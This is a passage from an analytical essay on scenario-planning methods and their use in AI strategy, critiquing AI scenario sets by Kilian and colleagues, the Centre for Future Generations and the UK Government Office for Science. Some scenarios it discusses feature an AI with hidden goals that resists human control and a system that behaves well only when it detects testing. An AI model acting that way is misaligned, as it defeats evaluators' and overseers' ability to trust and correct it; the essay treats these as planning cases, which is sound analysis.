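A logical exclusion follows from the meaning of the words. For example, a 1990s study of Swedish bomb shelters had "only largest cities" as one option for where to build and "all get same shelter quality" as one option for policy, and these contradict each other. The laboratory's exclusion of a single leading developer with a short lead is also logical, so nobody can dispute it without changing the definitions.

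An empirical exclusion depends on what people know about the world. Ritchey's example is that nobody can yet prevent an earthquake, although good building codes reduce the damage. The laboratory's exclusion of a long lead with weak security is empirical, and it could be wrong, because a rival that steals the leader's methods might still lack the chips to use them. If the laboratory drops this exclusion, six configurations return, for a total of 20. In the three of those six where existing tests miss hidden goals, the laboratory would probably do best to publish. Johansen recommends repeating the analysis with different judgements to see how much the results change.

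Normative exclusions rest on what people consider sensible or acceptable. When Ritchey's team worked with Swedish rescue services on accidents involving dangerous chemicals, the fire chiefs said any station could be given specialised equipment, but supplying it without training was bad policy. Ritchey (2022), in *General Morphological Analysis*, says that planners should use such exclusions with care and label them clearly. They make sense in a table of plans, where the planner controls the values, but they can be dangerous in a scenario set. If the laboratory deleted every future with one dominant developer and unreliable tests, on the grounds that nobody should allow such futures, they would be no less likely and the laboratory would have no plan for them.

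Planners can also exclude too much. Suppose someone at the laboratory wants to forbid "one developer, weak security" as well. This would change nothing at first, because the two existing exclusions already remove every such configuration. But if the laboratory later decides that a long lead can survive weak security, the extra exclusion would still keep out two configurations for no good reason. Ritchey therefore advises planners to check whether one driver in each pair directly limits the other, and to write down the reason for every exclusion.

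Ritchey also suggests merging neighbouring values if every pair judgement about them is the same. When the purpose is to make a decision, a planner should merge two values only if they also lead to the same choice. For example, "two to five" and "six or more" developers meet Ritchey's condition because both are compatible with everything else. But with a short lead, strong security and unreliable tests, the laboratory should share its method in confidence if there are two to five developers and publish it if there are six or more.

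### Field anomaly relaxation and the Swedish work

In 1971, at the Stanford Research Institute, Russell Rhyne developed a version of Zwicky's method for whole societies, which he called field anomaly relaxation. *Field Anomaly Relaxation*, a web page about the method, traces "field" to the psychologist Kurt Lewin, who described people as acting among many forces at once, and "relaxation" to an engineering technique of repeated correction. An anomaly is an incoherent combination, and the planner removes anomalies in several rounds until none remain.

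Zwicky and Rhyne worked by hand and marked each pair as possible or impossible. *Developing Scenario Laboratories with Computer-Aided Morphological Analysis* (Ritchey, 2009) describes how Ritchey and others at the Swedish Defence Research Agency began to use computers in the mid-1990s. The computers allowed finer judgements and let a group fix one value and see at once what else had to be true. If the publishing laboratory fixed security as weak, for example, it would find that the lead must be short and there must be at least two leading developers.

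For the rescue services, the Swedish team kept the accidents separate from the resources a service might have, such as training, equipment and plans. They then tested different combinations of resources against different accidents to find which improvements would help most. An alignment planner needs to separate drivers from levers in the same way.

### Norway's classes of scenario

Johansen, a researcher at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment (FFI), applied the method to Norway's security for the country's chief of defence. A small group of experts chose four drivers: who might threaten Norway, with what goal, by what method and with what means. These had 4, 4, 8 and 6 values, giving 768 configurations and 176 pairs of values to judge. Only 12 configurations remained, and the group sorted them into six classes.

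| Class | What it covers | Surviving configurations |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic attack | A state uses large forces to seize part of Norway and extract political concessions | 1 |
| Limited attack | A state uses smaller, ready forces to seize territory, deny access to it, or hit infrastructure or civilians | 3 |
| Coercive diplomacy | A state makes a show of force or applies economic pressure | 2 |
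| Terrorist attack | A network or individuals attack infrastructure or civilians for political ends | 3 |
| Criminality | A business or individuals break the law for profit | 2 |
| Military peacetime operations | A state holds exercises or gathers intelligence | 1 |

The classes don't specify whether Norway copes with the challenge, so planners can use them to test a defence plan. But several classes can occur in the same year, as with Critch and Russell's types of harm, so their probabilities need not add up to 100%. Planners should also consider whether the forces could handle two challenges at once.

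The group ruled out the most extreme case, conquest of the whole country, on empirical grounds. They found that only Russia might have a motive, and judged that it lacked the capacity because assembling the forces would give Norway and NATO time to respond. They therefore marked "state" and "control over entire territory" as incompatible. That also ruled out regime change as a goal, since they thought it would require full control.

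The judgement may well have been right, but it fits poorly with Johansen's main argument for the method, that it keeps rare and extreme events under consideration. Seeve and Vilkkumaa (2022), in *Identifying and visualizing a diverse set of plausible scenarios for strategic planning*, object to this kind of exclusion because forbidding a single pair can eliminate an interesting future. It would have been safer to keep conquest in the set and mark it as very unlikely. Empirical judgements also go out of date. FFI revised the classes in 2014 and 2018, and Johansen (2022), in *Scenario classes for force structure planning*, reviewed them again.

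### Planning for a class instead of one named threat

When the Soviet Union collapsed, NATO countries lost the specific threat they had planned against, and they began to prepare for a wider range of challenges. Norwegian planners now do this in two stages. In the first, they use each class of scenario to list what the armed forces must be able to do. A strategic attack, for example, requires them to defend territory, protect vital infrastructure and help allied reinforcements arrive.

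The planners then write specific cases within the class, varying the attack's size, direction and timing. War games and simulations of these cases show how much of each capability Norway would need. According to *Analytical Support to Norwegian Long-Term Defence Planning* (2016), a computer program then helps them find the cheapest set of units that meets all the requirements. One unit can serve in several classes, so preparing for six classes does not require six separate forces.

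An AI developer could plan against theft in the same way. If it names only one threat, such as a particular foreign intelligence service breaking into its network, it may spend its whole budget on network defences and overlook an employee who copies a model onto a drive. The class "someone steals a model" includes both. Specific cases within the class, such as a slow break-in over six months and a theft in a single night, would show how quickly the developer has to notice. But money spread across a class buys less protection against any one member of it. If the foreign service is by far the most likely thief, the developer would do better to plan mainly for that.

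In *Computational Scenario-based Capability Planning* (2009), part of a study of how many vehicles an army would need in 2025, Abbass, Bender and colleagues warn against averaging the results from different scenarios. If one scenario requires 100 armoured vehicles and another requires none, a fleet of 50 is too small for the first and wasteful in the second. They also warn that planning only for the worst case can lead to buying too much. In a hypothetical example, they work out good fleets for many scenarios, group similar fleets, and look for a sequence of purchases that leads from the present fleet to each group.

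### Choosing a small set that differs

The exclusions usually leave too many configurations to write up. Ritchey reports that between 1% and 10% usually remain, but that far more tend to remain in studies of the distant future, because people can rule out so little. The laboratory kept 14 of 24, or 58%. People find it hard to compare more than about five scenarios, so the planner has to choose which configurations to use.

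One approach is to cover every value at least once. Seeve and Vilkkumaa's program finds the smallest number of combinations that does this, while making the least consistent of them as consistent as possible. They used it with Finland's National Emergency Supply Organization. The laboratory has nine values in all and could cover them with three scenarios:

- one developer, a long lead, strong security, and tests that catch hidden goals
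- two to five developers, a short lead, weak security, and tests that miss them
- six or more developers, a long lead, strong security, and tests that catch them

This set is complete, but it is a poor guide to the decision. The laboratory would publish in the scenario with two to five developers and keep the method to itself in the others. It would miss the four cases in which it should share the method with only some developers or delay publication.

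Other methods choose scenarios that are as different from one another as possible. *Systematic exploration of scenario spaces* recommends this because planners often choose scenarios that all stay close to business as usual, or arbitrarily mix mild ones with extreme ones. But Seeve and Vilkkumaa point out that choosing the scenarios that differ most can leave out some values altogether. In *Scenario search*, Steinmann, Verstegen and colleagues (2025) therefore look for sets that are diverse, plausible and comprehensive.

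For a planner with a decision to make, large differences can even be a disadvantage. When two scenarios differ on all four drivers and lead to different choices, nobody can tell which driver was responsible. The laboratory would learn more from a set in which one driver changes at a time:

| Scenario | Change | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| A | Starting point: two to five developers, short lead, strong security, tests miss hidden goals | Share with all of them in confidence |
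| B | A with weak security | Publish |
| C | A with a long lead | Give to the careful developer |
| D | C with six or more developers | Give to the careful developer now and publish later |
| E | A with tests that catch hidden goals | Keep the method back |

These five scenarios include every choice that was best in any of the 14 configurations, and they show which driver changes the best choice. They omit the value "one developer", but this matters little because the best choice there is the same as in C or E. The laboratory could build this set only because it had already worked out its best choice in every surviving configuration. With thousands of them, it would need a computer model of the decision, or it could start from a set that covers every value and add close neighbours wherever the choice seems likely to change.

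### Polyscene

*Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, October 2026) automates the choice and adds a story to each scenario. Its program starts from the present situation and a list of possible events, such as one country threatening another. It searches for chains of events up to a fixed length and returns one chain for each combination of driver values it can reach. Morphological analysis produces only the combination, so the planner has to work out how that combination would come about.

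The program rejects chains in which people or countries act without a reason. It also requires that, by the end, something the organisation cares about has changed and the drivers have different values from those the organisation expects. This last requirement helps unsettle complacent managers, but it is unsuitable for testing a plan, because a planner also needs the expected future to see what the precautions would cost if nothing went wrong. Shell kept its "phantom" scenarios for much the same reason.

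In one case study, the program started from the state of the world on 1 January 2021 and considered wars among six countries. Six countries form 15 pairs, so there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible combinations of wars. With at most five events, the program reached eight combinations, which involved five pairs of countries. Three of those five pairs had fought by the start of 2026 (Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States), and none of the other ten pairs had.

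This is less impressive than it sounds, because Abdelwahed and colleagues published the rules after those wars had happened, and they present the comparison as an illustration, not a separate test. The results also depend on how many events the program allows. With seven events, it reached 11 combinations. One of them, simultaneous wars between Russia and Ukraine and between Iran and the United States, occurred in June 2025.

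A second case study, on shipping, shows that a scenario can have the right outcome but the wrong cause. In the program's scenario, ships diverted from the Panama Canal because of a blockage. Some cargo did divert in 2024, but because of drought. A company that had taken its signposts from the scenario would have watched for accidents and ignored rainfall.

### Limits of pair judgements, and practitioners' replies

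A compatible pair can still be very unlikely. In the earlier example, the laboratory gave a 5% chance to many developers combined with a long lead, yet 2 of its 14 surviving configurations (14%) have both. Similarly, keeping the method back is best in half of the configurations, but that does not mean there is a 50% chance that existing tests catch hidden goals.

Practitioners reply that they want to prepare for what could happen, and that they can grade their judgements. Ritchey marks each pair as a good fit, possible but doubtful, or impossible, and Johansen mentions a five-point scale. Seeve and Vilkkumaa add up such scores and keep the combinations with the highest totals, so one doubtful pair no longer rules out a future. The scores help separate odd futures from ordinary ones, but they are not probabilities, so a planner deciding how much to spend on each future still needs forecasts.

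Pair judgements can also miss conflicts among three values. Suppose the laboratory adds drivers for how much each leading developer must spend in a year ($10 billion or $50 billion) and how much investors will provide in total ($150 billion or $400 billion). Six developers could spend $50 billion each if investors provided $400 billion. If investors provided $150 billion, they could support six developers at $10 billion each, or three at $50 billion each. Every pair of values is therefore possible, but six developers spending $50 billion each would need $300 billion, which is impossible if investors provide only $150 billion.

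Rhyne's answer was to check twice. *Futures Map*, a text on military planning, describes field anomaly relaxation as filtering the pairs first and then examining whether each remaining combination makes sense as a whole. Nobody can examine thousands of combinations this way, but a planner can always examine the few that are about to become scenarios. A computer can also apply a rule about three or more values if someone thinks to write it. Polyscene's definitions allow such rules, but the present program accepts only pairs.

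Marking two values as compatible doesn't record which one causes the other. Weak security and a short lead can exist together because thieves have helped rivals catch up, or because a company with a small lead has cut its security spending. Better security would lengthen the lead in the first case, but in the second the company may refuse to pay for it until competition eases. The pair gets the same mark in both cases, so the laboratory cannot use the table to decide where to act.

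Johansen regards the absence of causes as an advantage, because planners who reason forward from visible trends tend to leave out large wars that escalate rapidly from small conflicts. This is a good argument for listing the challenges an army must be ready to meet, since it has to respond whatever started them. The argument is weaker for alignment strategy, where much of the work is preventing a danger or noticing it early. Ritchey lets people use causal arguments when judging a pair, but the finished table records only the verdict. A planner who needs the direction of influence has to record it separately, for example in a cross-impact balance.

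## Three AI scenario sets built by morphological analysis

At least three groups have used morphological analysis to build scenarios about AI. *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) combined 14 drivers to study risks to international security. The Centre for Future Generations combined nine drivers in a set for policymakers, and chose the method partly because Norway's security planners had used it successfully. British officials combined five drivers in 2023 for the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), and six for its successor, *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026).

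| Set | Drivers | Possible combinations | How the group narrowed them | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kilian and colleagues, 2022 | 14, with three or four values each | 15,116,544 | A program grouped pairs of values with similar expert scores | 4 |
| Government Office for Science, 2023 work | 5, with two extremes each | 32 | Compatibility judgements left 13, and experts voted on those | 5 |
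| Centre for Future Generations, 2025 | 9, yes or no | 512 | Four published exclusions leave 210, and the team's judgement did the rest | 5, with two endings each |
| Government Office for Science, June 2026 | 6, scored from 1 to 5 | 15,625 | Officials and experts revised the 2023 scenarios and replaced one | 5 |

The study with by far the most combinations did the least to check which values fit together.

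### Scores in place of compatibility judgements

Kilian and colleagues chose 14 drivers of three kinds: how AI technology develops and spreads, the competition and risks that surround it, and the means of controlling it. Four drivers have four values each and ten have three, which gives 4⁴ × 3¹⁰ = 15,116,544 configurations. They report 47 values in all, but their table lists 46, and only 46 is consistent with their total number of configurations.

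They then surveyed AI researchers, risk analysts and members of online alignment forums, who scored each value for its likelihood and its impact on society and security. They received 79 responses on likelihood and 42 on impact. Respondents scored each value separately, and a pair's score was the average of its two values' scores. For example, AGI (0.51 for likelihood) paired with a competitive transition to advanced AI (0.55) scored 0.53.

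Averaging two scores doesn't measure whether the values fit together. If these scores were probabilities, the pair could score at most 0.51, because two events can't happen together more often than the less likely one happens, and about 0.28 if the two were independent. The problem is worse for values that contradict each other. "Low" capability, which scored 0.27, means that AI stays roughly as able as it was in 2022. In a "fast" transition, which scored 0.45, a human-level system makes itself superintelligent within minutes, hours or days. No future can contain both, but their average is 0.36, higher than the score for low capability alone.

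The scores can't be probabilities. The three values for when advanced AI arrives (in under 20 years, in 20 to 40, or in more than 40) scored 0.42, 0.66 and 0.43, which add up to 1.51. The first two periods also overlap, because the survey defined the earliest as everything before 2040 and started the next in 2035.

The researchers describe a step for removing inconsistent pairs, but their only example is a value paired with itself. They kept 1,120 pairs, but values from different drivers can form only 981, so the 1,120 must include repeats or pairs of rival values from the same driver. It therefore seems unlikely that anyone judged compatibility as Johansen's group did for Norway. The researchers could have done so, since a panel that spent a minute on each of the 981 pairs would finish in about 16 hours.

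They also calculated correlations between the scores. A fast transition, for example, had a strong negative correlation with a wait of more than 40 years. These correlations are useful evidence of what the respondents believed, and they come closest to a test of fit. But two values can also receive similar scores because the same people are pessimistic about both.

Finally, a clustering program sorted the pairs into four groups with similar scores, and the researchers wrote a scenario around each. "Balancing Act" combines low-impact values: little progress, countries that turn inward, and no advanced AI for 40 years. "Emergence" combines high-impact values, such as a fast transition, an arms race, one secretive project and systems that seek power. The other two scenarios fall between these. In "Accelerating Change", technology advances faster than institutions adapt. In "Shadow Intelligent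 Networks", many modest systems become powerful by working together.

The stories are plausible, but a planner would struggle to use them. Values were grouped into the same scenario because respondents gave them similar scores, so Emergence contains most of the dangerous ones. If a plan fails there, nobody can tell whether the arms race, the speed or the secrecy was responsible. The survey is probably more useful than the scenarios. Respondents scored an arms race 0.86 for impact and 0.67 for likelihood, and AI that seeks influence 0.84 and 0.65, so both belong on a list of candidate drivers. They scored the likelihood that a single laboratory or government programme would develop and keep the first advanced system at only 0.38.

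The UK Government Office for Science had a much easier task in 2023. With help from more than 70 experts, it grouped 27 uncertainties into five drivers: capability, ownership and access, safety, level of use, and geopolitics. It gave each driver two extremes and checked whether each extreme was consistent with those of the other drivers, which takes 40 judgements. That left 13 of the 32 combinations, and experts voted for the ones they found most diverse and interesting. Voting is a reasonable way to find scenarios that people will want to discuss, but voters who want variety have no reason to choose futures that differ in only one driver, as those in the publishing laboratory's final set do.

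### Upstream, core and downstream factors

The Centre for Future Generations made the most careful attempt of the three to separate causes from outcomes. It looked for factors that could change large decisions, such as where to invest billions or what an international agreement should say. It reports 25 candidates, though its tables list only 22. It sorted them by their place in a chain of causes. Ten are upstream, meaning they matter mainly because they change other factors. A public backlash, for instance, could slow AI development and make an international agreement more likely. Three are downstream, meaning they follow from other factors. Job losses, for example, depend largely on how much AI systems can do without help. The centre used the nine in the middle as its drivers.

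| Core driver | What counts as "yes" |
|---|---|
| Economically useful agents | AI reliably does common office tasks of more than five steps and roughly matches people on tests of agency |
| Automated AI research | AI could make the whole process of AI research at least three times faster |
| Guardrails against misuse | Safeguards on closed models and biological design tools prevent large-scale misuse |
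| Scalable alignment | Developers can keep a system to their goals even when people can no longer check its work |
| Narrow US lead over China | The leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one |
| Clear front-runner | One developer is at least a year ahead of all others |
| Powerful open-weight models | Anyone can download a model that took more than 10²⁷ computing operations to train |
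| US–China race | Both governments have launched large projects to win a decisive advantage through AI |
| International safety agreement | At least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, restrict dangerous development by a binding agreement |

Most of these definitions are specific enough to serve as signposts. A planner can count how many countries have signed an agreement, while "high" global cooperation is too vague to check.

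Leaving out an upstream factor is safe only if all its effects pass through the core drivers. The centre put information security upstream because theft matters mostly by leaking models or helping China catch up. That may be true for a government, but the laboratory with the new training method would have to put security back in, because security determines whether the laboratory can share the method in confidence.

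An omitted factor can also reappear in the scenarios. The centre treated the disruption of chip supplies from Taiwan as upstream and left it out of the drivers. Yet its Arms Race scenario can end in Multipolar World, a sustained rivalry, or in Hot War, which includes an invasion of Taiwan. The centre added Multipolar World after reviewers questioned its assumption that an arms race would lead to open conflict. The addition improved the set, but none of the nine drivers covers whether China invades Taiwan. A company that buys its chips there would need a tenth driver, which would double the number of configurations to 1,024.

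Some of the core drivers still contain outcomes. Guardrails count as sufficient only if they prevent misuse that kills more than a million people, causes more than $100 billion in damage or shifts an election result by more than three percentage points. Each scenario therefore already determines whether a plan to prevent such misuse succeeds. A better definition would use how hard the guardrails are to defeat, such as whether a competent programmer could get round them within a week. The international agreement is also a poor background condition for the diplomats trying to negotiate it, though a company can reasonably use it as one.

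Kilian and colleagues mixed causes and outcomes much more. Their drivers include race dynamics, the dominant kind of risk (misuse, system failures or gradual damage to society) and the main technical danger. An arms race can lead developers to skip tests, which causes system failures, but the race and the failures are independent choices in their set. One value of the technical driver is that nobody can solve goal alignment, so a planner cannot use scenarios with that value to test whether an alignment programme would work. Removing the two risk drivers would divide the number of configurations by nine, to 1,679,616, and a planner could then ask which risk follows from each.

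### Four exclusions and 210 survivors

The Centre for Future Generations published four combinations that it excluded, so anyone can work out how much they removed:

- no scalable alignment and no automated AI research
- a US–China race without automated AI research
- powerful open-weight models without sufficient guardrails
- a clear front-runner and a narrow US lead, without an international agreement

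Automated research, alignment and the race have eight possible combinations. If AI has automated research, all four combinations of the other two are allowed. If it hasn't, only one is allowed (alignment solved and no race), so five remain. Three of the four combinations of open-weight models and guardrails remain, as do seven of the eight combinations of the front-runner, the US lead and the agreement. No exclusion affects economically useful agents, so both values remain possible. The total is 5 × 3 × 7 × 2 = 210 combinations.

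The rules therefore removed 302 configurations, and the team had to use judgement to reduce the remaining 210 to about ten stories. It grouped similar futures, decided which groups a policymaker most needed to see, and merged variations that didn't change the main narrative. Twenty outside experts commented on the drafts. An average of 21 configurations for each ending is not unreasonable, but another team could have followed the same rules and published quite different scenarios.

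The exclusion of some open-weight futures has the most serious consequences for policy. The centre says it wanted to leave out futures in which people can download powerful models and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It considers such futures plausible but thinks misuse is more relevant to policy. But if every scenario with downloadable powerful models includes a disaster, a government deciding whether to ban their release will always find the ban worthwhile. It will never see the benefits it would lose by banning them in a future where nothing goes wrong.

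The published rule does the opposite. It removes open-weight models combined with insufficient guardrails, where misuse is most likely, and keeps the combination that the centre wanted to drop. The count is 210 either way. Neither version quite works, because the guardrails driver covers only closed models and biological design tools, so companies could protect their closed models perfectly while criminals misused an open-weight one.

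The rule about a front-runner overlooks the possibility that the front-runner is Chinese. If an American developer is a year ahead of everyone, it is also a year ahead of its Chinese rivals, so the US lead can't be narrow. But if the front-runner is Chinese, the leading American developer is behind, and therefore less than a year ahead. Both drivers are then "yes", and the rule deletes that future. The centre also describes a narrow lead as at least a year when explaining the rule, although its table says less than a year.

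This omission matters to an American official who plans to make AI safer by regulating American companies, because those regulations would not apply to Chinese companies if China led. The Government Office for Science suggests that slower progress would make China more likely to overtake the United States. A single driver with three values (a long American lead, a close race, and a long Chinese lead) would be clearer than two yes-or-no drivers and a rule to connect them.

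Another exclusion removes futures with neither scalable alignment nor automated AI research, which looks like the situation when the centre published the set. The centre reasoned that alignment is less critical if AI never becomes capable enough to automate research. That is a reason to ignore the alignment driver in futures without automated AI research, but the rule instead keeps only those in which researchers have solved alignment. A foundation that used the 210 remaining scenarios to decide whether to keep funding alignment research during a slowdown would find no slowdown scenario in which that research was unfinished.

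The centre also ruled out scenarios in which governments race without automated AI research, because it thought AI would not become a national security priority until it could speed up its own development. But governments can race towards a technology they only expect to be possible. The American government set up the Manhattan Project before anyone had produced a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction. By June 2026 the Government Office for Science was describing arms-race dynamics as already visible, while still treating the full automation of AI research as uncertain.

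The last two rules also tilt the set towards automated research, which appears in half of the original 512 configurations but in 168 of the 210 that remain, or 80%. That share is not a probability, and the centre chose not to assign any. Readers can see these problems only because the centre published its definitions and rules. It also acknowledged that people judge plausibility differently.

### Labour displacement and take-off in the British set

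In 2026, the Government Office for Science kept its earlier drivers with small changes and split labour displacement from adoption, bringing the total to six. Each scenario has a score from 1 to 5 on every driver. A high score isn't always good, since a 5 for displacement means that AI mostly replaces workers.

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
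|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The split was sensible, because people can use AI widely without losing their jobs to it. In Augmented Growth, most companies use AI to produce more, and people stay involved in most tasks. In Transformation Economy, AI is equally capable but replaces many office workers, and only half of them find new jobs. But displacement is still an outcome, and the set lists it alongside three of its causes. The office says that systems that are more capable, more secure and more widely adopted are likely to displace more workers.

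A labour ministry therefore can't use Transformation Economy to test a retraining scheme, because the scenario already includes how many people find work. The office's research on displacement suggests a better driver, the barriers to automation, which include legal barriers and people's preference for dealing with other people. A ministry could set these barriers as strong or weak and work out how many jobs disappear with and without its scheme.

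When the British health department adapted the set, it similarly kept access, security, adoption and global cooperation as uncertainties and examined the workforce as one of several areas that each future would affect. Worker displacement then became a result of each scenario instead of part of its definition.

The set also has no scenario in which the most capable AI systems are well aligned. Take-Off is the only scenario that scores more than 3 for capability, and it has the lowest score for security. Its leading AI system has acquired hidden goals during training, resists human control and already runs critical systems. Suppose the British government is deciding whether to pay for early access to the best American systems for its hospitals and power grid. In Take-Off this would be a terrible idea. If the same systems were well aligned, refusing them might leave Britain poorer and less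 able to defend itself. Without a scenario like that, the government can't tell whether its answer depends on how capable the systems are or on whether they are safe.

Transformation Economy is the closest scenario to Take-Off with better security, but its capability score is two points lower and three other scores also differ. The office could fill the gap by adding a copy of Take-Off with security raised to 4. It has reason to expect high capability and low security to go together, since safety measures tend to lag behind capability, and lag further when progress is fast. That makes a safe take-off less likely, but an unlikely scenario can still be worth testing, particularly if it would reverse the decision.

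The Government Office for Science's 2023 set separated capability from safety better. It had two scenarios with very capable AI. In "Unpredictable Advanced AI", open-source developers release powerful agents with few safeguards. In "Advanced AI on a Knife Edge", a large company launches a system that has passed every agreed check, but its evaluators suspect that it behaves well because it detects that they are testing it. The two scenarios scored 1 and 4 for safety, although they also differed in who controlled the technology, so the comparison is not clean. The office merged them in 2026 because both dealt with misalignment.

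The merger also removed the reader's uncertainty about whether the system is safe. A minister in Knife Edge doesn't know, and a real minister probably wouldn't either. In Take-Off, the reader learns the hidden goals, while the people in the story see only isolated incidents and repairs that seem to work. A workshop facilitator could restore the uncertainty by giving participants only what those people can see, and revealing the rest after they have decided.

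The security driver is also too broad for alignment planning. It covers both whether systems do what their operators intend and whether criminals can misuse them. In Transformation Economy, systems generally behave as intended, but attackers still get considerable help from models that anyone can download. The single score of 4 doesn't show this difference. An alignment laboratory would need separate scores for misalignment and misuse, because its research might prevent one and have little effect on the other.

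### Overlapping scenarios, and no British policy

The Government Office for Science lets its scenarios overlap because the future will contain elements of several, and the world could move from one to another. To keep the scenarios short, the office focuses on the most pressing issues in each, so a problem described in only one may arise in all of them.

The office did not try to estimate probabilities, but forecasters could assign them to the three capability trajectories behind the five scenarios. Those trajectories, in which progress slows, continues or accelerates sharply by 2030, cover the range of possibilities, and only one can be true. Forecasters would not have to decide whether a particular future counts as Open Frontier.

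Both British sets leave out any new action by the UK government so that officials can use them to test policies. Other governments' policies, such as American export controls and China's industrial strategy, remain in the scenarios as drivers. A single department may need to add some UK government decisions back in, because it doesn't control them all. The health department, for example, can't set tax or energy policy, so it may need to include the Treasury's decisions as a driver.

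Leaving out policy made the 2023 scenarios gloomy. Most experts the Government Office for Science consulted thought good outcomes would require government action, so the office deliberately included no largely favourable future. Officials testing a safety rule therefore couldn't examine its drawbacks in a world that was going well. The office added Augmented Growth in 2026, partly to make the set more balanced. In that scenario, dangerous incidents have led allied countries to agree on safety standards, AI systems are mostly secure, and the economy is booming. A department can now ask whether a strict British rule would add anything under those conditions.

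The office also suggests testing plans against shocks, such as failed policies, trends that stop or unexpected events. In one of its examples, a system of safety checks fails because nobody can evaluate a general-purpose AI across everything it might do. A planner should add the same shock to all five scenarios, as with the theft in the publishing laboratory's grid.

### Drivers that events have overtaken

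A driver is worth including only while its value is still uncertain. For example, the Centre for Future Generations listed the American presidential election of November 2024 among its upstream factors. The vote took place while the centre was still developing the set, and the team revised its stories to reflect the result.

When Kilian and colleagues ran their survey, AI could still have remained about as capable as it was in 2022. Progress since then has ruled that out, which removes one of the four values of their capability driver and a quarter of their configurations, leaving 11,337,408. It also removes the basis of Balancing Act, their mildest scenario. A planner who wants a future with slow progress now has to start the slowdown from today's systems. In Slow Burn, for example, progress slows after 2028, but AI still writes nearly all code by 2030.

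The centre's driver for economically useful agents, whether AI can reliably do office tasks of more than five steps, is also close to settled. According to METR figures cited by the Government Office for Science, the length of software tasks that leading models could complete about half the time rose from roughly 4 minutes of human work in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. Reliability and performance on messier work are still uncertain, but the number of steps is now of little use as a test. The Government Office for Science has moved its own scale to keep up, so a capability score of 1 in 2030 still means systems substantially more capable than those of 2026. Comparing the 2023 and 2026 scores directly would therefore be misleading.

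The health department went further and assumed high capability in all its scenarios. It reasoned that advanced AI was coming regardless and that the open question was how the health service would use it. This let the department concentrate on drivers that could change its decisions, but it would leave the department unprepared for a long slowdown, which the office still considers plausible.

Other drivers have a known value today but could change again. The Government Office for Science reports that open-weight models, in which China leads, reach the level of the best closed models after about three months. That suggests the American lead is narrow, so the centre's driver currently has the value "yes". But in Transformation Economy, open-weight models are around 18 months behind by 2030. The lead should therefore stay in the set as a driver, with its present value as the starting point of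 each story, whereas an election result can become part of the background.

Some definitions are now poor measures of what the planner wants to know. The Centre for Future Generations calls an open-weight model powerful if its developers used more than 10²⁷ computing operations to train it. It estimated that the largest training run of 2024 used 4.6 × 10²⁶, and assumed that this figure would grow by a factor of 2.5 to 3.5 a year, depending on the scenario. On those assumptions, the largest run passes the threshold in 2025 in every scenario.

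The amount of computing is also an unreliable guide to capability, partly because of better algorithms and changes in training methods, as the centre acknowledges in its notes on training runs. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after two years developers could match a model trained with 10²⁷ operations by using about 1.1 × 10²⁶. Someone could then publish a model as dangerous as those the centre had in mind, and the driver's value would still be "no". A government that had chosen the threshold as its signpost for tightening biological security would act too late.

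The driver for automated AI research is whether AI could make the whole research process three times faster, but the centre tracks it with RE-Bench, a set of seven research tasks from METR. The best score in 2024 was 0.75, where 1 matches a strong reference solution, and the centre expects scores to stop being informative a little below 1.7. A high score would show that AI can do those seven tasks, but not whether research as a whole had sped up, since a laboratory may still have to wait for chips or for people to choose the next experiment. A more direct measure would be to ask laboratories how long comparable projects take now and how long they took a year ago.

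It would be just as simple to replace the compute threshold with a capability test. The driver could be defined by whether anyone can download a model that can run a cyberattack for several weeks without human help, as AI systems can in the Open Frontier scenario. Evaluators could check each major release against that definition, and more efficient algorithms would not make it obsolete.

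## Recording which drivers influence which

Suppose a foundation is deciding whether to campaign for strong regulation of AI. It builds a scenario set from three drivers: AI progress (fast or slow), rivalry between developers (high or low) and regulation (strong or weak). Regulation counts as a driver because the foundation can lobby but cannot legislate. No value of one driver contradicts a value of another, so a compatibility check would keep all eight configurations.

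But the drivers influence one another. Rivalry speeds up progress, fast progress raises the stakes and so intensifies rivalry, and strong regulation slows progress and reduces rivalry. A world with slow progress, high rivalry and weak regulation could exist for a while, but it is hard to see what would keep progress slow. To find combinations with this kind of problem, the foundation has to record the direction and strength of each driver's influence on the others.

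### Cross-impact balances

Gordon and Hayward introduced cross-impact analysis in 1968. They and their successors collected experts' judgements about how events affect one another and used those judgements to calculate likely futures. Critics objected that such judgements could not support complex calculations. Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle, at the University of Stuttgart, developed a simpler version called cross-impact balances in 2001 and described it fully in 2006. The user only has to add small numbers and compare the totals. *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2009) restates the method and proves several results about it.

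Experts take each value of each driver and score how strongly it promotes or hinders every value of the other drivers, usually from −3 to +3. They score only direct influences, because the calculation brings out the indirect ones. The foundation's experts might give these scores:

| Value in the scenario | Push towards fast progress | Push towards high rivalry | Push towards strong regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
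| Fast progress | – | +2 | +1 |
| Slow progress | – | −1 | 0 |
| High rivalry | +2 | – | −2 |
| Low rivalry | −1 | – | +1 |
| Strong regulation | −2 | −1 | – |
| Weak regulation | +1 | 0 | – |

Each score has the opposite sign for the alternative. For example, high rivalry has a score of −2 for its effect on strong regulation and +2 for its effect on weak regulation, perhaps because governments don't want to hold back their own companies. Fast progress has a score of +1 for its effect on strong regulation because it alarms voters.

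For each value of a driver, the foundation then adds up the pushes from the other drivers:

total for a value = the sum of the scores it receives from the values chosen for the other drivers

A configuration holds if, for every driver, no alternative has a higher total than the chosen value. Ties count as holding.

One possible configuration is fast progress, high rivalry and weak regulation. Fast progress receives +2 from high rivalry and +1 from weak regulation, a total of +3, so slow progress has −3. High rivalry receives +2 from fast progress and 0 from weak regulation, a total of +2. Strong regulation receives +1 from fast progress and −2 from high rivalry, a total of −1, so weak regulation has +1. Each of the three chosen values scores higher than its alternative, so the configuration is consistent.

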